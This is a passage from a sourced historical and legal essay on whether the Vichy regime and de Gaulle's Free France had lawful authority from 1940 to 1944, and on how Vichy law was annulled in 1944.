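# Vichy France, Free France and the postwar annulment of Vichy law

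## France under two governments, 1940 to 1944

The Vichy regime was the government that Marshal Philippe Pétain led from July 1940 to August 1944, during the German occupation of France. It called itself the French State and sat at Vichy, a spa town in the unoccupied part of the country. General Charles de Gaulle founded the rival movement, Free France, in London in June 1940. He moved its leadership to Algiers in 1943 and to Paris in 1944, where it became the government of the liberated country. Each side claimed to be the only lawful authority in France. On 9 August 1944, de Gaulle's side declared Vichy's legislation void in an ordinance (a decree with the force of a statute) but kept most of it in force for the time being.

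### From the defeat to the Liberation

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and broke the French armies within weeks. The government left Paris on 10 June and ended up in Bordeaux, where Prime Minister Paul Reynaud resigned on 16 June. President Albert Lebrun appointed Pétain in his place. Pétain was 84 and a national hero for his defence of Verdun in the First World War. He asked Germany for an armistice, and his delegates signed it on 22 June.

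De Gaulle, until then a junior minister under Reynaud, had gone to London, where he broadcast an appeal over British radio on 18 June. In the English version reprinted by Masaryk University (2009), he invites French soldiers, engineers and armament workers on British soil to contact him, but does not claim to govern anyone. On 28 June Winston Churchill's government recognised him as leader of all the Free French.

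On 10 July 1940 the two chambers of the French parliament, sitting together at Vichy, voted by 569 to 80 to give Pétain the power to issue a new constitution, which he never did. The next day he declared himself head of the French State, gave himself the power to make laws and adjourned the chambers until further notice.

That summer several colonies, including the French Congo, went over to de Gaulle. On 24 October 1940 Pétain met Hitler at Montoire and made collaboration with Germany official policy. Three days later de Gaulle issued a manifesto at Brazzaville, in the French Congo, that described the body at Vichy as unconstitutional and subject to the invader. He promised to account for his acts to the representatives of the French people as soon as the people could freely choose them.

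Allied troops landed in North Africa on 8 November 1942, and on 11 November German troops moved into the southern zone of France, which the armistice had left unoccupied. The Allies had kept de Gaulle out of the landings. In Algiers power passed first to Admiral François Darlan, who had been one of Pétain's chief ministers, and then, after Darlan's assassination, to General Henri Giraud. De Gaulle reached Algiers on 30 May 1943. On 3 June he and Giraud signed the ordinance that created the French Committee of National Liberation (the "Algiers Committee"), with both generals as presidents. By November de Gaulle was its only president, and the Committee had set up a consultative assembly of Resistance delegates and former parliamentarians. According to the Sénat's *L'Assemblée consultative provisoire* (2024), the Committee did this to strengthen its standing with the Allied governments.

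On 3 June 1944, three days before the Normandy landings, the Committee renamed itself the Provisional Government of the French Republic. Its first regional commissioner took office at Bayeux, in Normandy, on 14 June, while fighting continued nearby. A second Allied force landed in Provence on 15 August, and Paris was liberated on 25 August. At the city hall that day, Georges Bidault, who chaired the council of the Resistance, asked de Gaulle to proclaim the Republic. De Gaulle refused because, in his view, the Republic had never ceased to exist and Vichy had always been void. The Allies did not formally recognise his government until 23 October. Pétain spent the last months of the war in a castle at Sigmaringen, in southern Germany, where the Germans housed the remnant of his regime.

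### Who issued the rules, and where

The armistice divided European France in two along a demarcation line, so people took orders from different authorities depending on where they lived. According to the appendix to the agreement in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940), the line started at the Swiss border near Geneva, ran west past Bourges to a point about twenty kilometres east of Tours, and then turned south to the Spanish frontier.

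The occupied zone lay north and west of the line and included Paris and the whole Channel and Atlantic coast. According to Wikipedia's *Armistice of 22 June 1940*, it covered about three-fifths of European France. German military commanders issued ordinances there, Vichy's statutes also applied, and French officials had to carry out both. The armistice required Pétain's government to instruct those officials to comply with the German commanders, so a prefect (the state's chief representative in a department) could not refuse German orders out of loyalty to Vichy. In theory Vichy had as much authority in this zone as in the south, but according to the Ville de Paris' *Vichy in Paris*, the Germans held the power over justice, police, finance, the economy and culture, while Vichy kept a delegation in the capital.

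In the unoccupied zone, south of the demarcation line, Pétain's government alone made the rules until November 1942. It continued to legislate after German troops arrived, but the Ville de Paris judges that the government's sovereignty had by then "virtually disappeared". A person in Lyon could obey the same French officials in December 1942 as in October, under statutes with the same signature, although the power behind them had changed.

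Germany annexed Alsace-Moselle (the border departments of Bas-Rhin, Haut-Rhin and Moselle) de facto and ruled it through its own civil administration, although the armistice did not provide for this. The French Sénat records that the Germans forced the region's members of parliament to resign, that the Sénat's president, Jules Jeanneney, protested, and that Vichy did not react.

The armistice left the empire in French hands, as the Armistice Museum's *The 1940 Armistice clauses* (2018) notes. Vichy made the rules in each colony until the colony changed sides or Allied or Free French forces arrived. After that de Gaulle made them or, for a time in North Africa, Giraud did. Chad, Congo, Oubangui-Chari (today the Central African Republic), Cameroon, Polynesia, New Caledonia and the French trading posts in India joined de Gaulle in the summer of 1940, and Gabon followed in November. Réunion and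 Madagascar came under his administration later, and in March and April 1943 his movement published its first ordinances "restoring republican legality" for those two islands. The legal situation was most tangled in Algeria, where by May 1944 René Cassin, the law professor who headed de Gaulle's legal committee, counted seven bodies of law in force at once, including those of the old Republic, Vichy, Giraud and the Algiers Committee.

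### Legality, title and nullity

Pétain's appointment in June 1940 had a good claim to be legal under the existing rules on who could govern, and some of de Gaulle's own lawyers said so. In February 1943 a Free French law commission in London debated whether the texts of the Bordeaux cabinet, from the weeks before the vote at Vichy, should count as valid. Pierre Tissier, a jurist from the Conseil d'État (the state's legal adviser and highest administrative court), argued that they should, because Lebrun had appointed that cabinet in the form that the constitutional laws prescribed. De Gaulle objected even to applying the words "French Republic" to it. According to *L'avenir des lois de Vichy* (Le Crom, 2006), a legal historian's study of what became of Vichy's statutes, the commission sided with Tissier by six votes to two, but the later ordinances went the other way. The Free French took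 time to settle the date on which lawful government had ended. De Gaulle's first ordinance, in October 1940, took French legislation up to 23 June as its basis, whereas the annulment ordinance of 1944 covered everything after 16 June 1940, the day of Pétain's appointment.

People may claim legitimacy, the right to be obeyed, on grounds other than legality. In May 1943 the National Council of the Resistance, a clandestine body of delegates from resistance movements, parties and trade unions, unanimously recognised de Gaulle as leader of the Resistance. The constitution gave the council no say in who governed France, but the Sénat describes its motion as an element of legitimacy that Giraud, whose position rested on an appointment in Algiers, did not have.

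A government's title is the legal ground on which it claims the right to rule, and its control is its power to do so. Title and control were separated throughout France in these years. In Paris in 1941, Vichy claimed title but the Germans had most of the control. In Strasbourg the Germans had complete control, but no clause of the armistice gave them title. In 1944 the Provisional Government called Vichy an *autorité de fait*, or de facto authority, which is a body that governs in fact while others deny its title.

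The remaining terms describe what a government can do with the acts of an earlier one whose right to govern it rejects. In a letter of 22 December 1943, de Gaulle asked his legal committee to sort Vichy's texts into groups and propose one of three treatments for each. The treatments, as quoted by Le Crom, were nullity, which erases past effects, validation, and repeal that leaves past effects in place.

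- **Nullity** is the status of an act that the law treats as never having been law, so that its past effects can be undone. By a decree of 19 November 1941 Vichy stripped three Jewish senators, Moïse Lévy, Abraham Schrameck and Georges Ulmo, of their seats. Among the acts that the Gouvernement provisoire de la République française's *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944) lists as void are all those that set up or applied discrimination against Jews. The decree fits that description, so in law the three men had never lost their seats by it.
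- **Repeal** ends an act for the future and leaves its past effects in place. Vichy did this to its own laws. On 6 January 1941 it allowed schools to offer religious instruction as an option in normal class hours, and on 10 March it repealed that permission, an episode that Lochak (2017), in *L'œuvre législative de Vichy, d'hier à aujourd'hui*, uses to show how cautious the regime's religious policy was. Lessons that a school had given in February remained perfectly lawful.
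- **Validation** is a later decision by the restored Republic that a Vichy act stands. The ordinance of 1944 provisionally validated, with effect back to June 1940, the administrative acts of the whole period. If an official had appointed a village schoolteacher in 1942, say, the appointment held.

The Provisional Government declared all of Vichy's legislation void in principle, but nullity did not take effect automatically. A statute continued to apply, and courts could enforce it, until the government issued a formal finding of nullity, an express statement that the particular act was void.

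### What people had to decide

While the two governments competed, anyone who held an office or received an order had to decide whose orders to follow. Colonial governors faced this decision in the summer of 1940, and so did mayors. René Coty, a senator, declined Vichy's nomination as mayor of Le Havre because he would not vouch for a government whose policy he condemned. Victor Le Gorgeu, mayor of Brest, lost his post after refusing to put through a motion of confidence in Pétain. Neither man could know who would win, and the ordinance that settled Vichy's legal status was still years away. A law-following AI, an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means even when its user wants them, would face the same decision. In France in 1941, it would have had to work out which of the two rival authorities, if either, was making the law before it could refuse an illegal order.

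After the Liberation, lawmakers had to decide which of Vichy's statutes to keep. Some were easy to condemn, but others had little to do with the regime's ideology or mixed it with older plans. For example, Lochak points out that French reformers had put the offence of failing to help a person in danger in a draft criminal code in 1934. Vichy enacted it on 25 October 1941 in a wider form that also let courts punish people who failed to report a planned attack on German troops. To keep the sensible duty that the Republic had wanted without keeping a tool of the occupation, lawmakers could retain only part of the law.

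The restored Republic also had to decide whom to hold responsible. By the Sénat's count, special courts opened some 160,000 case files on suspected collaborators, many of whom could argue that they had obeyed the government in place. The Republic took far longer to settle whether the French state was responsible for Vichy's crimes. For half a century it disowned them on the grounds that Vichy had never been the lawful government. A president first accepted the state's responsibility in a speech on 16 July 1995, and the courts began to compensate victims in the 2000s.

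## Checking Pétain's authority against the constitution

In 1940 France was a parliamentary regime, the Third Republic, whose constitution consisted of a few short laws of 1875 that any prefect or judge could look up. Pétain's claim to rule under those laws developed in stages. President Lebrun appointed him prime minister on 16 June, and on 9 July the chambers agreed to revise the constitution. On 10 July they voted jointly to give him a mandate to produce a new one, and from 11 July he issued acts that gave him the powers of both government and parliament. An official checking whether a Vichy order had a lawful source had to test each stage, because even if Pétain's appointment in June was lawful, his decrees in July might not be.

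### The appointment of 16 June

Under the laws of 1875, the President chose the prime minister without needing a prior vote, and the ministers then answered to the chambers. After Reynaud resigned, President Lebrun picked Pétain, who had been deputy prime minister since May. Pierre Tissier, a Free French jurist, defended this appointment in London but opposed the regime. According to *Vichy's Sham Constitutionality* (Koessler, 1945), Tissier's 1942 book described the constitutional acts that Pétain issued later as "so many coups de force".

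Parliament normally held a vote of confidence in a new prime minister, but Pétain's came late. Henning records in *La résistance légale des présidents des chambres, Jules Jeanneney et Édouard Herriot* that on 9 July the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies separately passed resolutions declaring confidence in him. Loewenstein (1940) argued in *The Demise of the French Constitution of 1875* that the chambers had implicitly ratified anything unconstitutional the Pétain government might have done before then. He applied the same reasoning to Édouard Daladier, the prime minister who had taken France into the war. Vichy was prosecuting Daladier and his colleagues partly on the ground that they had declared war without parliament's consent. But parliament had repeatedly voted confidence in Daladier's cabinet afterwards, so if such votes ratified Pétain's earlier acts, they also ratified the declaration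 of war.

De Gaulle objected to what the Bordeaux cabinet did, above all its request for an armistice. An official could think the armistice a disaster and still find no fault in Pétain's appointment. This remains true even though Vichy's laws were later declared void from 16 June.

### The rules for changing the constitution

Article 8 of the law of 25 February 1875 set the procedure for revising the constitution. Each chamber first had to resolve separately that revision was necessary. The two then sat together as the National Assembly, which could amend the constitutional laws by an absolute majority. The chambers passed their resolutions on 9 July. The only senator to vote against was the Marquis de Chambrun.

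The National Assembly could lawfully meet at Vichy, although it traditionally sat at Versailles, which German troops now held. A law of 11 July 1938 allowed the government to move the executive and both chambers out of Paris after consulting the chambers' presidents, and a decree of 8 July 1940 moved them provisionally to Vichy. The presidents, Jules Jeanneney of the Senate and Édouard Herriot of the Chamber of Deputies, relied on the same law in 1941, when Vichy tried to send their offices to separate spa towns.

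A law of 14 August 1884 added a clause to article 8 that barred anyone from proposing a revision of the republican form of government. This rule was harder to apply because French lawyers had never settled whether such a clause could bind the National Assembly. Loewenstein cites two standard treatises that disagree on the wider question of whether the Assembly's powers had limits. Joseph Barthélemy, a law professor, held that they did, and Adhémar Esmein held that they did not. Barthélemy, whose view would have constrained the regime, became Pétain's minister of justice in January 1941.

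The meaning of "republican" was also unsettled. If a republic is only a state without a hereditary monarch, Pétain's rule qualified. Loewenstein points out that there have been aristocratic and oligarchic republics, and republics with corporative ruling bodies. He also looked to the United States, whose constitution guarantees each state a republican form of government. In a 1912 case, the plaintiffs claimed that Oregon had broken this guarantee by letting voters legislate directly, and the Supreme Court left the question to Congress. French officials had even less guidance, since no French court had ruled on the 1884 clause. After sixty-five years of parliamentary government, however, the natural reading of the clause excluded a ruler with no fixed term, no election and no working parliament.

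### The law and the vote of 10 July

The law has a single article. In the French text reprinted by Masaryk University, the National Assembly gives "all power" to the government of the Republic, under the authority and signature of Marshal Pétain, to promulgate a new constitution of the French State by one or more acts. The constitution had to guarantee the rights of work, family and country. The nation had to ratify it, and the assemblies it created would apply it. Lebrun signed the law as President and Pétain countersigned as prime minister.

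Contemporaries already found the wording awkward. Koessler asked how the Republic could be reconciled with "the French State", and "all power" with the restrictive words that followed it. The drafting history helps with the second question. Pierre Laval, the former prime minister who managed the bill for Pétain, first proposed that the new assemblies ratify the constitution. Koessler calls those assemblies "the government's dummies". A rival bill required the nation's acceptance. According to a 1942 article in the Virginia Quarterly Review under the pen name Civilis, Laval changed his text to win over deputies who had fought in the previous war. Ratification by the nation was therefore a concession the Assembly had bargained for, so it is hard to dismiss as a formality.

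The vote was 569 to 80, with 20 abstentions. *80 parlementaires qui ont dit NON à Pétain* (2020), a French school document, counts 846 members on parliament's rolls that day, against 907 in 1939. It says 670 took part, which leaves 176 absent. Other counts differ by one or two. According to Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940*, the missing included members killed in the fighting, others whom circumstances kept away, and the Communists, who had lost their seats after the German-Soviet pact of 1939.

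The most contested absences were those of the 27 members who had sailed on the liner *Massilia* on 21 June to continue the war from North Africa. In a speech honouring the 80, the president of today's Assemblée nationale named Daladier, Georges Mandel, Jean Zay and Pierre Mendès France among them. When extreme-right members at Vichy attacked the passengers, Jeanneney and Herriot defended them. Herriot said that they had left with the Pétain government's consent, on a ship the authorities had assigned them, and that he had tried in vain to get permission for them to return in time for the vote. If he was right, the government sent opponents abroad and then kept them there while it changed the constitution.

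These absences could not have changed the result. Even if every absent member and abstainer had voted no, the law would have passed by 569 to 277. Lawyers disagreed over whether to count the seats, the sitting members or the votes cast, but Koessler notes that 569 was enough under every proposed method. A majority of the 846 members was 424, and a majority of the 907 was 454.

A stronger objection is that the members voted under pressure. Léon Blum, a Socialist former prime minister who voted no, later said that they were swayed by fear of the fascist leader Jacques Doriot's gangs in the street, General Maxime Weygand's soldiers at Clermont-Ferrand and the Germans at Moulins, on the demarcation line. Civilis adds that the members had no free press and no contact with public opinion, and that Laval spread a false rumour that Weygand was planning a military coup, to make the "Pétain solution"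 seem the lesser evil. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, another former prime minister, supported that solution only once he believed the rumour.

Both accounts come from men with a reason to excuse parliament, and fear was not the only motive for voting yes. Koessler mentions Pétain's prestige, which led even Jeanneney and Herriot to urge deference to him on 9 July, and the near-universal belief that Germany had won. Eighty members voted no in the same room, under the same threats. The laws of 1875 set no standard for how free a vote had to be, so an official could record serious doubts about this vote without being able to cite a rule it broke.

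A more precise argument starts from Laval's deception of the Assembly. He promised, in Pétain's name, that the two chambers would keep working with "diminished activity". Koessler treats Laval's declarations as official commitments of Pétain's government that lawyers should read into the law. On that reading, the Assembly validly consented, but to much less than Pétain took. Civilis likewise maintains that most of the 569 who voted for the law wanted to reform the institutions, and that nobody had raised the abolition of the Republic.

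### Whether the Assembly could give its power away

In December 1940 René Cassin published "A coup d'état: the so-called constitution of Vichy" in the London review *La France Libre*. De Gaulle's Organic Declaration had rejected the legality of the Vichy government a month earlier, as Chemins de mémoire's *The institutional challenges for Free France* notes, and Cassin supplied the legal reasoning at length. He challenged the vote itself. The laws of 1875 gave the National Assembly the constituent power, the power to make or replace a constitution, and fixed how it had to use that power. Cassin argued that the Assembly could debate and adopt a text but could not commission someone else to decide it, because it held the power in trust and had no authority to pass it on.

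Pétain's defenders answered that the National Assembly could delegate its power to make constitutions, just as parliament could delegate its power to make laws. Parliament had several times in the 1930s given governments "full powers" to legislate by decree, and Laval's own cabinet of 1935 had governed that way.

The precedents for Pétain's powers were weak, because no earlier French delegation covered the constitution itself. During the First World War, according to *Les conditions posées pour le recours aux décrets-lois sous la Troisième République*, parliament let the government settle only specified matters by decree. In 1917 it refused Aristide Briand's government a general delegation on the ground that this was unconstitutional. Later laws also delegated only ordinary legislation, and the chambers remained in place to withdraw the powers. The nearest parallel in Loewenstein's notes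 is a German law of 30 January 1934 that allowed Hitler's cabinet to enact new constitutional law. The framers of the Fourth Republic, the regime that France adopted in 1946, thought that decree-laws had helped to bring about the French State, so article 13 of their constitution forbade parliament to delegate its power to legislate.

A better defence starts from Esmein's view that nothing limited the National Assembly. On this view, the Assembly could amend article 8 itself and replace the old procedure with one in which Pétain drafted a constitution and the nation ratified it. Cassin's principle does not easily defeat this argument, since the Assembly would have changed the rules of revision instead of giving away its power under them. But anyone who argues this way has to accept the whole new procedure. Its only remaining safeguard is ratification by the nation, so the defence depends on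 whether Pétain respected that requirement.

In a passage that Loewenstein quotes, Barthélemy, later Pétain's justice minister, defined Caesarism as a system in which sovereignty belongs to the people, who hand it to one man by an express act of will. Both Napoleons held plebiscites, but Pétain never did, so his regime fell short even of this authoritarian tradition.

### What Pétain did with the mandate

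Pétain issued three constitutional acts on 11 July and a fourth on 12 July. In Act No. 1 he declared that he was assuming the functions of head of the French State, and he repealed the article of 1875 on the election of the President. The act did not mention Lebrun, who had signed the law of 10 July as President. Act No. 2, which ibiblio's *Establishment of the Vichy Government, July 10, 1940* gives in English, granted Pétain "full governmental powers". He appointed ministers who answered only to him, and he made the laws in the council of ministers until new assemblies existed. Even after that, he could legislate alone in a crisis. The only limit he accepted was that he needed the assemblies' prior consent to declare war. Act No. 3 adjourned the chambers until he chose to summon them. Act No. 4 made Laval his successor if anything prevented him from governing before the nation had ratified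 the constitution.

These acts did not comply with the law of 10 July in several ways. The law gave its mandate to the government of the Republic, but Pétain used it to create a personal office under another name. He had authority to promulgate a constitution, but he took the power to make ordinary laws, which the mandate did not mention. The law had not suspended the laws of 1875, yet Pétain repealed parts of them on his own authority when the nation had ratified nothing.

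Tissier argued that ratification was a condition precedent, so no constitutional act could take effect until the nation had approved it. On the rival reading it was a condition subsequent, so the acts took effect at once and would lapse if the nation refused them. The text gives the rival reading some support, since the Assembly had allowed Pétain to proceed by "one or more acts". Koessler also cites a French dictionary that defines ratification as the confirmation of something already done or promised. Pétain presented his acts as interim measures, but Tissier replied that the condition applied to temporary changes as much as to permanent ones.

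The condition-subsequent reading has the odd result that Pétain could rule without the nation's approval for as long as he put off asking for it, because the law set no deadline. In July 1940 an official could fairly have allowed him some time. The country was in chaos, someone had to issue decrees while the chambers were dispersed, and a free referendum was hardly possible with the Germans occupying three-fifths of the country. But the difficulty of ratifying a new constitution was a reason to keep the old one in force in the meantime. It didn't justify letting one man hold every power without being bound by either.

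The defence weakened over time. Masaryk University lists seventeen constitutional acts between July 1940 and November 1942, including five on the succession to Pétain and others imposing oaths of loyalty on officials. During the war, TIME's *Foreign News* reported that a proposed constitution lay on Pétain's desk, with "a democratic electorate at the bottom checked by an aristocracy at the top". He signed a draft in 1944 but never put it to the nation. Act No. 12, of 17 November 1942, raised a new difficulty because it let Laval, by then head of the government, issue laws on his own signature, although the Assembly had asked for Pétain's.

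Jeanneney and Herriot, the presidents of the two chambers, tried to hold Pétain to the limits of his mandate while staying in office. Herriot wrote in his memoirs that on 11 July the breach of trust was complete and the coup d'état plain. He wanted to resign, but Jeanneney persuaded him to stay, and for two years they relied on Act No. 3, under which the chambers still existed. Early in 1942, as Pétain's health failed, they planned for his death. Under the regime's own acts, his powers would pass to Admiral Darlan. The presidents reasoned that the Assembly had delegated the constituent power to Pétain personally, so it would return to the Assembly when he died. They meant to summon the Assembly, either with Darlan's agreement or with the signatures of half the members of each chamber. According to Henning, a commentary published in Vichy France in 1942 by the law professor Julien Laferrière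 supported the premise that the delegation was personal.

Vichy abolished the chambers' permanent offices in August 1942. It argued that the law of 16 July 1875 required the chambers to re-elect them every year, although Pétain himself had forbidden the chambers to meet. The presidents of the two chambers replied that the Assembly had given its mandate to the government of the Republic, and that anyone who removed the essentials of the Republic from French institutions violated that mandate. Yet in January 1941 Jeanneney had told Pétain that he condemned the statute against Jews but that it had to be obeyed because it was the law. According to Henning, both men thought Pétain had only amended the regime of 1875. They believed he held power legally but used it badly, and did not see until 1942 that his misuse of power might destroy his legal right to it.

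### The result, date by date

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 1940 | Lebrun appoints Pétain prime minister | Passes |
| 9 July 1940 | Each chamber resolves to revise the constitution | Passes |
| 10 July 1940 | The National Assembly votes the mandate | Passes on procedure and numbers; disputed on pressure, on delegation and on the 1884 rule |
| 11–12 July 1940 | Pétain takes legislative power and adjourns the chambers | Fails on Tissier's reading; defensible for a time as an interim measure |
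| 17 November 1942 | Laval may issue laws alone | Fails: the mandate required Pétain's signature |
| August 1944 | Vichy falls with no ratified constitution | Condition never met |

An official could have compared Pétain's first acts with the constitutional law that same week, because the official gazette printed the law on 11 July 1940 and the acts on 12 July. On 19 July, The Spectator's *The Future of France* carried a French correspondent's judgement that the change was a "coup d'état". By October Loewenstein, working in the United States from newspaper reports, had called it a "coup d'état from above" and described how such coups keep whatever constitutional links they can to the old order.

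Pétain's authority also depended on the kind of order. If the acts of 11 and 12 July were void, he was still the prime minister whom Lebrun had appointed. A prefect who received a routine instruction about food supplies in August 1940 could trace it to that appointment and to ordinary executive power. He could not do the same with the statute of 3 October 1940, which barred Jews from public office, because it was legislation, and under the laws of 1875 only the chambers could pass legislation. The statute rested solely on Act No. 2, the weakest basis for Pétain's authority.

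## Checking de Gaulle's authority without a vote

An official who concluded that Pétain had no power to legislate still had no reason to obey de Gaulle. Pétain could at least cite a presidential appointment and a vote in parliament. De Gaulle's post as a junior minister had lapsed with Reynaud's cabinet on 16 June 1940. The government at Bordeaux then stripped him of his rank, as the New Zealand newspaper report *Bordeaux Government Repudiated* recorded at the time. In August a Vichy court martial sentenced him to death in his absence. That sentence was valid only if Vichy had the authority to set up the court, so it could not settle which side was lawful.

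### What Free France claimed

De Gaulle first gave a legal basis for his position in June 1940, when he announced a French National Committee in London. He argued that the capitulation had made the Bordeaux government dependent on the enemy and that the French people could not express their will. He therefore claimed force majeure, meaning that events beyond anyone's control excused a departure from the normal rules. According to *France Utterly Reduced*, another New Zealand report, the committee would answer "either to the legal, established French Government as soon as such exists" or to the people's representatives once they could assemble. No better-known Frenchman came forward to lead the movement, and the British dealt with de Gaulle alone.

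By the autumn de Gaulle had the support of several colonies and had stopped offering to answer to a government. In the Brazzaville manifesto of 27 October he declared that there was no longer a properly French government, and promised to account to the people's freely chosen representatives. His June wording might have included the existing chambers, but after they voted for Pétain, he would answer only to newly elected representatives.

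He added the legal argument on 16 November in an "organic declaration". According to *Who Speaks for France?* (Chin, 2020), he traced an unbroken line from the constitution of 1875 to Free France, and argued that Vichy had invalidated itself by departing from republican law. He also argued that Vichy lacked the "fullness of freedom" that a government needs to govern. This second argument did not depend on a flaw in the vote of 10 July, because even a properly appointed government could lose its freedom to an occupier.

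By two ordinances issued at Brazzaville, also dated 27 October, de Gaulle created an Empire Defence Council to direct the war effort, guard security and negotiate with foreign powers. Chemins de mémoire calls it the first organ of government of Free France. Danan disagreed after examining the articles one by one in *La nature juridique du conseil de défense de l'empire*. Article 3 left decisions to the leader of the Free French, who would consult the council "if need be". Article 5 gave the work of ministers to heads of department whom he appointed. De Gaulle picked the nine members by name, among them Cassin and the governors Félix Éboué and Henri Sautot, and the council never met. Danan's reading fits the text better, and it means that from October 1940 de Gaulle was legislator, executive and constitution-maker at once.

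He and his colleagues replaced this arrangement several times:

| Date | Body | Who held power |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1940 | Empire Defence Council, Brazzaville | De Gaulle, with nine advisers of his choice |
| 29 January 1941 | Administrative Conference, London | De Gaulle, with his heads of department and any council members in London |
| 24 September 1941 | French National Committee, London | De Gaulle as president, with commissioners in the role of ministers |
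| 3 June 1943 | Algiers Committee | De Gaulle and Giraud jointly, then de Gaulle alone from November |
| 3 June 1944 | Provisional Government, Algiers and then Paris | The same body under a new name |

Churchill had suggested the London committee of 1941, partly so that de Gaulle's authority would look less dictatorial. Its founding ordinance required the committee to discuss legislation and to submit it to a future national parliament for ratification as soon as possible. In the ordinance of June 1943, de Gaulle and Giraud promised that the Algiers Committee would hand its powers to a provisional government formed under the laws of the Republic, no later than when the whole country was free. A year later the Committee instead renamed itself the Provisional Government, although no law of the Republic provided for this.

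### Holding the Republic's powers in trust

All these texts rested on the claim that the Republic had never ceased to exist in law. If, as Cassin argued, the National Assembly could not give away its constituent power, then Pétain's constitutional acts were void and the laws of 1875 were still in force in 1941. But nobody in France could apply them. President Lebrun had withdrawn from public life, Pétain had adjourned the chambers and the Germans held Paris. De Gaulle concluded that someone had to exercise the Republic's powers for the nation until it could take them back.

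French civil law had a similar rule for private affairs. A person who looks after an absent neighbour's business without being asked can bind the neighbour to what he has done, provided he manages it well and accounts for it afterwards. The analogy helps explain de Gaulle's position, but it does not help to choose between two people who both step in.

The thesis that the Republic had survived in law did not establish that de Gaulle was the man to hold its powers. Lebrun had never formally resigned, and Jeanneney and Herriot ran their offices as presidents of the two chambers until August 1942. Constitutionally, all three ranked far above de Gaulle, a former junior minister. His advantage was practical, since he was out of German reach, held French territory and was still at war with Germany.

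According to Chin, Cassin accepted in an October 1941 article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* that Free France was not legally a French government. Cassin argued that its legal status mattered less than its purposes, which were to defend the empire, free the country and give the French back their liberties. Chin thinks Vichy had the stronger legal case, and that this may be why the Gaullists relied so heavily on honour and morality.

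Danan argues instead that once the first colonies had joined, Free France was no longer an authority in exile but an "insurrectional government" with its own territory. Such a government does not need a constitutional claim to power, since it rests on a successful revolt. De Gaulle had good reason to avoid the label. If the Republic had continued, his followers were its loyal servants and Vichy's men were the rebels, whereas a revolt would have given the two sides equal standing until one of them won.

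De Gaulle's complaint that Vichy was not free raises the same question about him, since in 1940 he depended on British money and ships. An agreement with Churchill on 7 August, which Cassin helped draft, partly answered it. Chin notes that it classed the British funding as a loan and let his force keep its French uniforms, language and discipline. De Gaulle stipulated that his troops would not make war on France, though he did not count a puppet French government as France. Danan points out that de Gaulle signed the agreement in his own name, so the British could later have treated it as a contract with a private person raising volunteers. For a time, the British also opposed publication of the Brazzaville ordinances in Britain, and the official gazette of French Equatorial Africa had to print them instead. Free France was a dependent ally, but Vichy was much more dependent, because Germany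 occupied most of the country and held more than a million French prisoners of war.

De Gaulle's claim to represent the French people was weaker. In a statement of May 1941, which *Vichy Traitors* reprinted, his headquarters spoke "on behalf of the French people, of whom we are the true representatives". It denied Vichy's right to speak for France because the French had never "legally or freely elected" it, but they had not elected de Gaulle either. According to Chin, Pétain's popularity stayed largely intact well into 1942, so he might well have won a free vote in 1941. In the Brazzaville manifesto, de Gaulle spoke of millions of French subjects who had chosen to continue the war. Most of them were colonial subjects without a vote, and the choice was made by their governors and officers or, in Gabon, imposed by de Gaulle's troops.

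Exiles and Allied officials also worried about what de Gaulle would do with power. The Free French responded with promises that became more specific over time. In a manifesto of June 1942, de Gaulle condemned both the pre-war regime and Vichy's taste for "personal power", and promised that a National Assembly elected by all French men and women would decide the country's future. The Spectator took this as an implicit rejection of a dictatorship under de Gaulle. He also made clear that, although he based his claim to authority on the Third Republic, he did not intend to return the power he held in trust to its institutions.

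### Darlan, Giraud and the rival chain of title

After the Allied landings of November 1942, Algiers had an authority with better formal credentials than de Gaulle's. Admiral Darlan, who was in the city visiting his son in hospital, took charge in Pétain's name with American consent. According to Danan, Darlan relied on Constitutional Act No. 4 *quater*, which had made him Pétain's successor, and on a telegram from Pétain that Danan calls mythical. Pétain publicly disowned him.

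In December Darlan set up an Imperial Council of the governors, residents-general and military commanders whom Vichy had appointed in North and West Africa. Danan finds it very similar to de Gaulle's council at Brazzaville, since both were consultative bodies made up largely of the men who ran the colonies. He infers that the French associated legitimacy so closely with a deliberative body that even Darlan needed one, if only for show. This similarity is a reason not to take de Gaulle's council as evidence of consent.

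One of Vichy's constitutional acts named Darlan, so an official who accepted those acts would have had to take his claim seriously in those weeks. Only the presence of the American army gave officials who thought the acts void a reason to obey him.

Darlan's assassination on 24 December broke even that chain. The Imperial Council, made up of Vichy appointees, claimed the right to elect his successor and had settled on General Charles Noguès, the resident-general in Morocco, whose troops had fired on the Allies in November. Danan records that the council chose Giraud instead after General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander, issued an ultimatum.

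*Paroles françaises* (de Gaulle, 1943), a collection of de Gaulle's statements, includes his remarks to journalists on 9 February. He told them that French authority could rest on either Vichy, which offered only a semblance of legitimacy, or the Republic. He said he had looked for the basis of Giraud's administration in its decrees and could not find it. "Is it Vichy or is it the Republic?" he asked. He dismissed the idea that the dispute was a rivalry between two generals, and argued that applying the Republic's laws in North Africa, with a free press and the right of assembly, would unite the empire very quickly.

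Giraud moved towards de Gaulle's position. On 14 March 1943 he declared void Vichy's constitutional acts, laws and decrees after 22 June 1940, as La Dépêche Algérienne's *Par ordonnance en date du 14 mars 1943* (1943) reported. This also removed the legal basis for his own appointment, because Darlan had created the council that chose him, and Darlan's title came from one of the acts Giraud had annulled. From then on both generals claimed to serve the Republic, but neither could show that it had appointed him.

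### The Tréveneuc law

In January 1943, de Gaulle cited 1870 as a precedent. He noted that after Napoleon III's defeat, the men of the Government of National Defence took power provisionally in the Republic's name to carry on the war. The parallel was imperfect because most of those men were elected deputies for Paris, and they held a general election about five months later.

The assembly chosen at that election had tried to make sure that nobody would need to improvise again. On 15 February 1872 it adopted, by 480 votes to 75, a law proposed by the Viscount of Tréveneuc. If someone unlawfully dissolved parliament or prevented it from meeting, the elected council of each department was to assemble at once, see to public order and choose two delegates. The delegates would gather wherever the lawful ministers and any escaped deputies had taken refuge, and could act once at least half the departments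 were represented. They were to run the country provisionally and restore parliament's independence. If parliament had not reassembled within a month, they had to call a general election. Every public official had to obey them or forfeit his post.

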